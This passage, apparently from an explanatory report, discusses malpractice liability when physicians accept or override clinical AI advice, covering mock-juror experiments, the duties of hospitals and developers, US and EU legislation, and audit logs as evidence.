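The requirement that physicians understand the output is harder to defend. Berz suggests meeting it with methods such as SHAP and heat maps, but accepts that explanations can overwhelm physicians instead of helping them. Ablation tests show that an explanation can also be convincing without reflecting what drove the output. If a court held that physicians had a duty to follow a tool because its explanation was convincing, it could penalise those who were right to doubt it.

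Berz argues that a physician may also be negligent for following advice that contradicts the clinical signs, or for using a tool outside its intended purpose. When a mistake could be grave and the tool gives no intelligible reason for its advice, the physician may have to investigate further. Independent confirmation, such as an examination or a laboratory result, makes relying on the tool much easier to defend.

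### How mock jurors judge physicians who reject advice

In the United States, lay jurors often decide whether care was reasonable after hearing experts from both sides. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how jurors might treat AI advice. In March 2020, a nationally representative sample of US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Depending on the version, an AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or five times that dose, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient.

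Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, recruited in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Scenario | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German adults | German physicians |
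|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard advice, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard advice, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual advice, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual advice, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The later paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Every group was harshest on the physician who rejected standard advice. The 2019 analysis implied that physicians would be rated better for rejecting unusual advice in favour of standard care, but the later study found no significant difference in any group between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. Both papers conclude that people give weight to the standard of care and to the AI's advice.

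That conclusion is less certain for the German physicians. If both factors mattered, rejecting advice should have counted more against the fictional physician when the advice was standard, but the test for this wasn't significant (P = 0.23). The German physicians may have favoured following the AI whether or not its advice was standard.

The US penalty for rejecting standard advice also fell by more than half, from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern held, but the size of the fall matters to a physician worried about how a jury would judge them. The studies recruited through different companies, so the fall doesn't prove that attitudes changed.

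The patient was harmed in every version of the experiments, so accepted advice was always wrong and rejected advice was always right. The experiments therefore can't show how jurors would treat a physician who correctly overrode bad advice but whose patient was harmed for another reason.

Radiologists have a more direct cause for concern. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment published in NEJM AI with more than 1,300 adults. They read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in another, and decided whether each was liable. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five conditions, one without AI and four with it. The results for the brain bleed included:

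| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect" until they see its error rates. Jurors could also have reasoned, more soundly, that the software's detection of the bleed was some evidence that it was visible on the scan. The software's false alarms would then matter to the defence, because dismissing an alert looks more reasonable if nine out of ten such alerts are wrong. A hospital's local validation figures could therefore help its radiologists in court.

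Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may also reduce a radiologist's legal risk. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did. According to AJMC (2026), the study can't predict real verdicts, and nobody knows whether reading twice would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

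None of these experiments varied the quality of the physician's written reason, so they can't show whether "old note documents anaphylaxis" would persuade a jury better than "clinical judgement", though it does give a defence lawyer a specific fact to cite.

### Responsibility of the hospital and the developer

A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own. It might itself be negligent if it chose a tool without checking the evidence, failed to train staff, or ignored signs that the tool's performance had declined. Medical Economics lists validation, training, consent procedures and auditing among the relevant duties. If the woman's hospital had learned in its silent trial that old allergy notes didn't reach the tool, and had turned on the antibiotic advice anyway, she would have a strong claim against it.

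Developers are more likely to face product liability claims, which focus on defects in a product's design or warnings. A patient could argue that displaying "no known allergies" when the allergy list is blank is a design defect. But US courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. Developers can also argue that their duty was to warn the physician, who then made an independent decision.

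The US Supreme Court held in 1996 that FDA's 510(k) clearance generally doesn't block state-law claims about a device's safety. In 2008, it held that premarket approval, FDA's most demanding route, blocks many of these claims.

Contracts also affect who pays. In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), the health lawyer Dan Silverboard said that many vendor contracts require a physician to sign off on recommendations and broadly disclaim liability. He thought a vendor could still be liable for a wholly deficient product, such as one trained on false data. A disclaimer between vendor and hospital usually doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it, but it can stop the hospital from recovering its losses from the vendor.

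Suppose a jury awards the woman's family $1 million and assigns 40% of the fault to the physician, 35% to the hospital and 25% to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the hospital owes $350,000. If the hospital agreed in its contract to reimburse the developer for patients' claims, it also pays the developer's $250,000, for a total of $600,000. A hospital should look for such a clause before signing.

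Sara Gerke, who co-wrote the 2019 JAMA article, told Medical Economics that physicians and hospitals bear the burden of liability under current law. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey of radiologists in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful result, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Two US Senate bills would shift liability in opposite directions. The RISE Act, which Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers who publish specified information about their product from many lawsuits over errors that occur when licensed professionals use it. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in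 January 2027.

The EU's new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, presume that a product was defective. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

### The override record as evidence

An override record can be a physician's best defence. In the woman's case, it would show that the physician noticed the allergy, gave a different antibiotic within minutes and had a specific reason. Silverboard advises physicians to document whether they used AI, whether they followed it and why.

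The same log can help the patient's lawyer. If a physician dismissed a correct sepsis warning four seconds after it appeared and chose "clinical judgement" from the menu, the log would suggest that the physician never considered the warning. Some hospitals also store AI findings permanently on the image, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If a radiologist rejects an AI finding of a bleed and the patient did have one, jurors can see the marked scan when they already know the finding was correct.

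Fear of being penalized for disagreeing with the AI can lead physicians to accept advice they doubt. In the brain-bleed experiments, a radiologist could have avoided that penalty by accepting every AI warning. But stroke patients without a bleed may need a drug that dissolves clots, and a physician who accepted a false warning of bleeding would withhold it. The patient could be left disabled, even though the record would look safer for the physician.

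The record can also lead people to blame the physician, who has the least control over the tool. It contains the physician's name, the time and the button pressed, but it may not show that the vendor chose the wording, that the hospital knew the allergy feed was incomplete, or that the physician had 12 other patients. A fair investigation would include the validation results, earlier complaints, staffing levels and vendor's messages as well as the physician's entry. If several physicians had already reported false allergy statements, the record would become evidence against the hospital for leaving the function on.

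Keeping no record has its own risks. Berz describes the English case *Keefe*, where an employer had failed to carry out required noise measurements, so the court treated the employee's evidence more favourably. But in *Shawe-Lincoln*, a missing call log didn't count against the defendant because there had been no duty to keep it. Berz expects courts to apply similar reasoning when a hospital fails to preserve a tool's output or the clinician's response. The argument for applying it will be stronger once the EU's postponed log-keeping duties take effect.

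A court probably won't infer negligence from a harmful error alone. Berz points out that even well-tested tools produce false positives and negatives, and that control over the tools is usually spread among several parties.

### Disclosure and quality-review files

In a US lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other unless a legal privilege protects them. In a case about an override, these could include the audit log, the validation reports and the hospital's correspondence with the vendor. A vendor may object that the documents contain trade secrets, but courts can limit who sees them instead of keeping them out of the case.

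Once a hospital reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to stop any automatic deletion of relevant records. If it loses electronic records in a federal case, the judge can tell jurors to assume the contents were unfavourable, but only if the hospital meant to deprive the other side of them. The judge can impose lesser penalties for carelessness. Most malpractice cases are in state courts, where the rules vary.

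Quality-review files have more protection. A 2005 federal law makes certain material confidential if a hospital assembles it to report to a patient safety organisation, but the law does not cover the original records. State laws often protect peer review too, though the extent varies. Florida's constitution, for example, gives patients a right to records of adverse medical incidents.

The protection can also work against a physician. If the committee judged her override appropriate, she may be unable to show its conclusion to a jury. Her defence would then depend on the clinical note and the audit log, so the hospital shouldn't keep its only account of the facts in a protected file. Before the first serious case, it should also decide with a lawyer how to handle the committee's work, because labelling that work "confidential" afterwards may not protect it.

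Hospitals sometimes hesitate to correct a fault because the correction might look like an admission of negligence. Federal courts and most state courts generally don't allow a later repair as proof of earlier negligence. A hospital that learns of the missing allergy notes faces much greater legal risk if it does nothing, because the next injured patient could show that it knew about the problem.

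### Protection for clinicians who override

US law gives clinicians no general immunity for overriding software in good faith. Many states prohibit employers from punishing health workers who report unsafe care, but simply ordering a different antibiotic from the one the software recommended may not count as a report. The EU AI Act includes a duty to make overrides possible, but that duty has been postponed, and it does not excuse a physician who overrides carelessly.

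Hospitals can remove the penalties they control. A written policy could promise that nobody will face discipline for a reasonable override that turns out badly, and that the hospital's insurance and legal support will be the same whether the physician accepted or rejected the advice. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because it would protect a physician who dismissed a correct sepsis warning without looking at the patient.

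The Shenzhen hospital's liability rule is a poor model because it makes liability for an override depend on the outcome. Under a better rule, liability would depend on whether the physician had a sound reason at the time, both for overriding the tool and for accepting wrong advice from it. Otherwise, agreeing with the tool is safer for the physician even when the patient has reported an allergy to the recommended drug.
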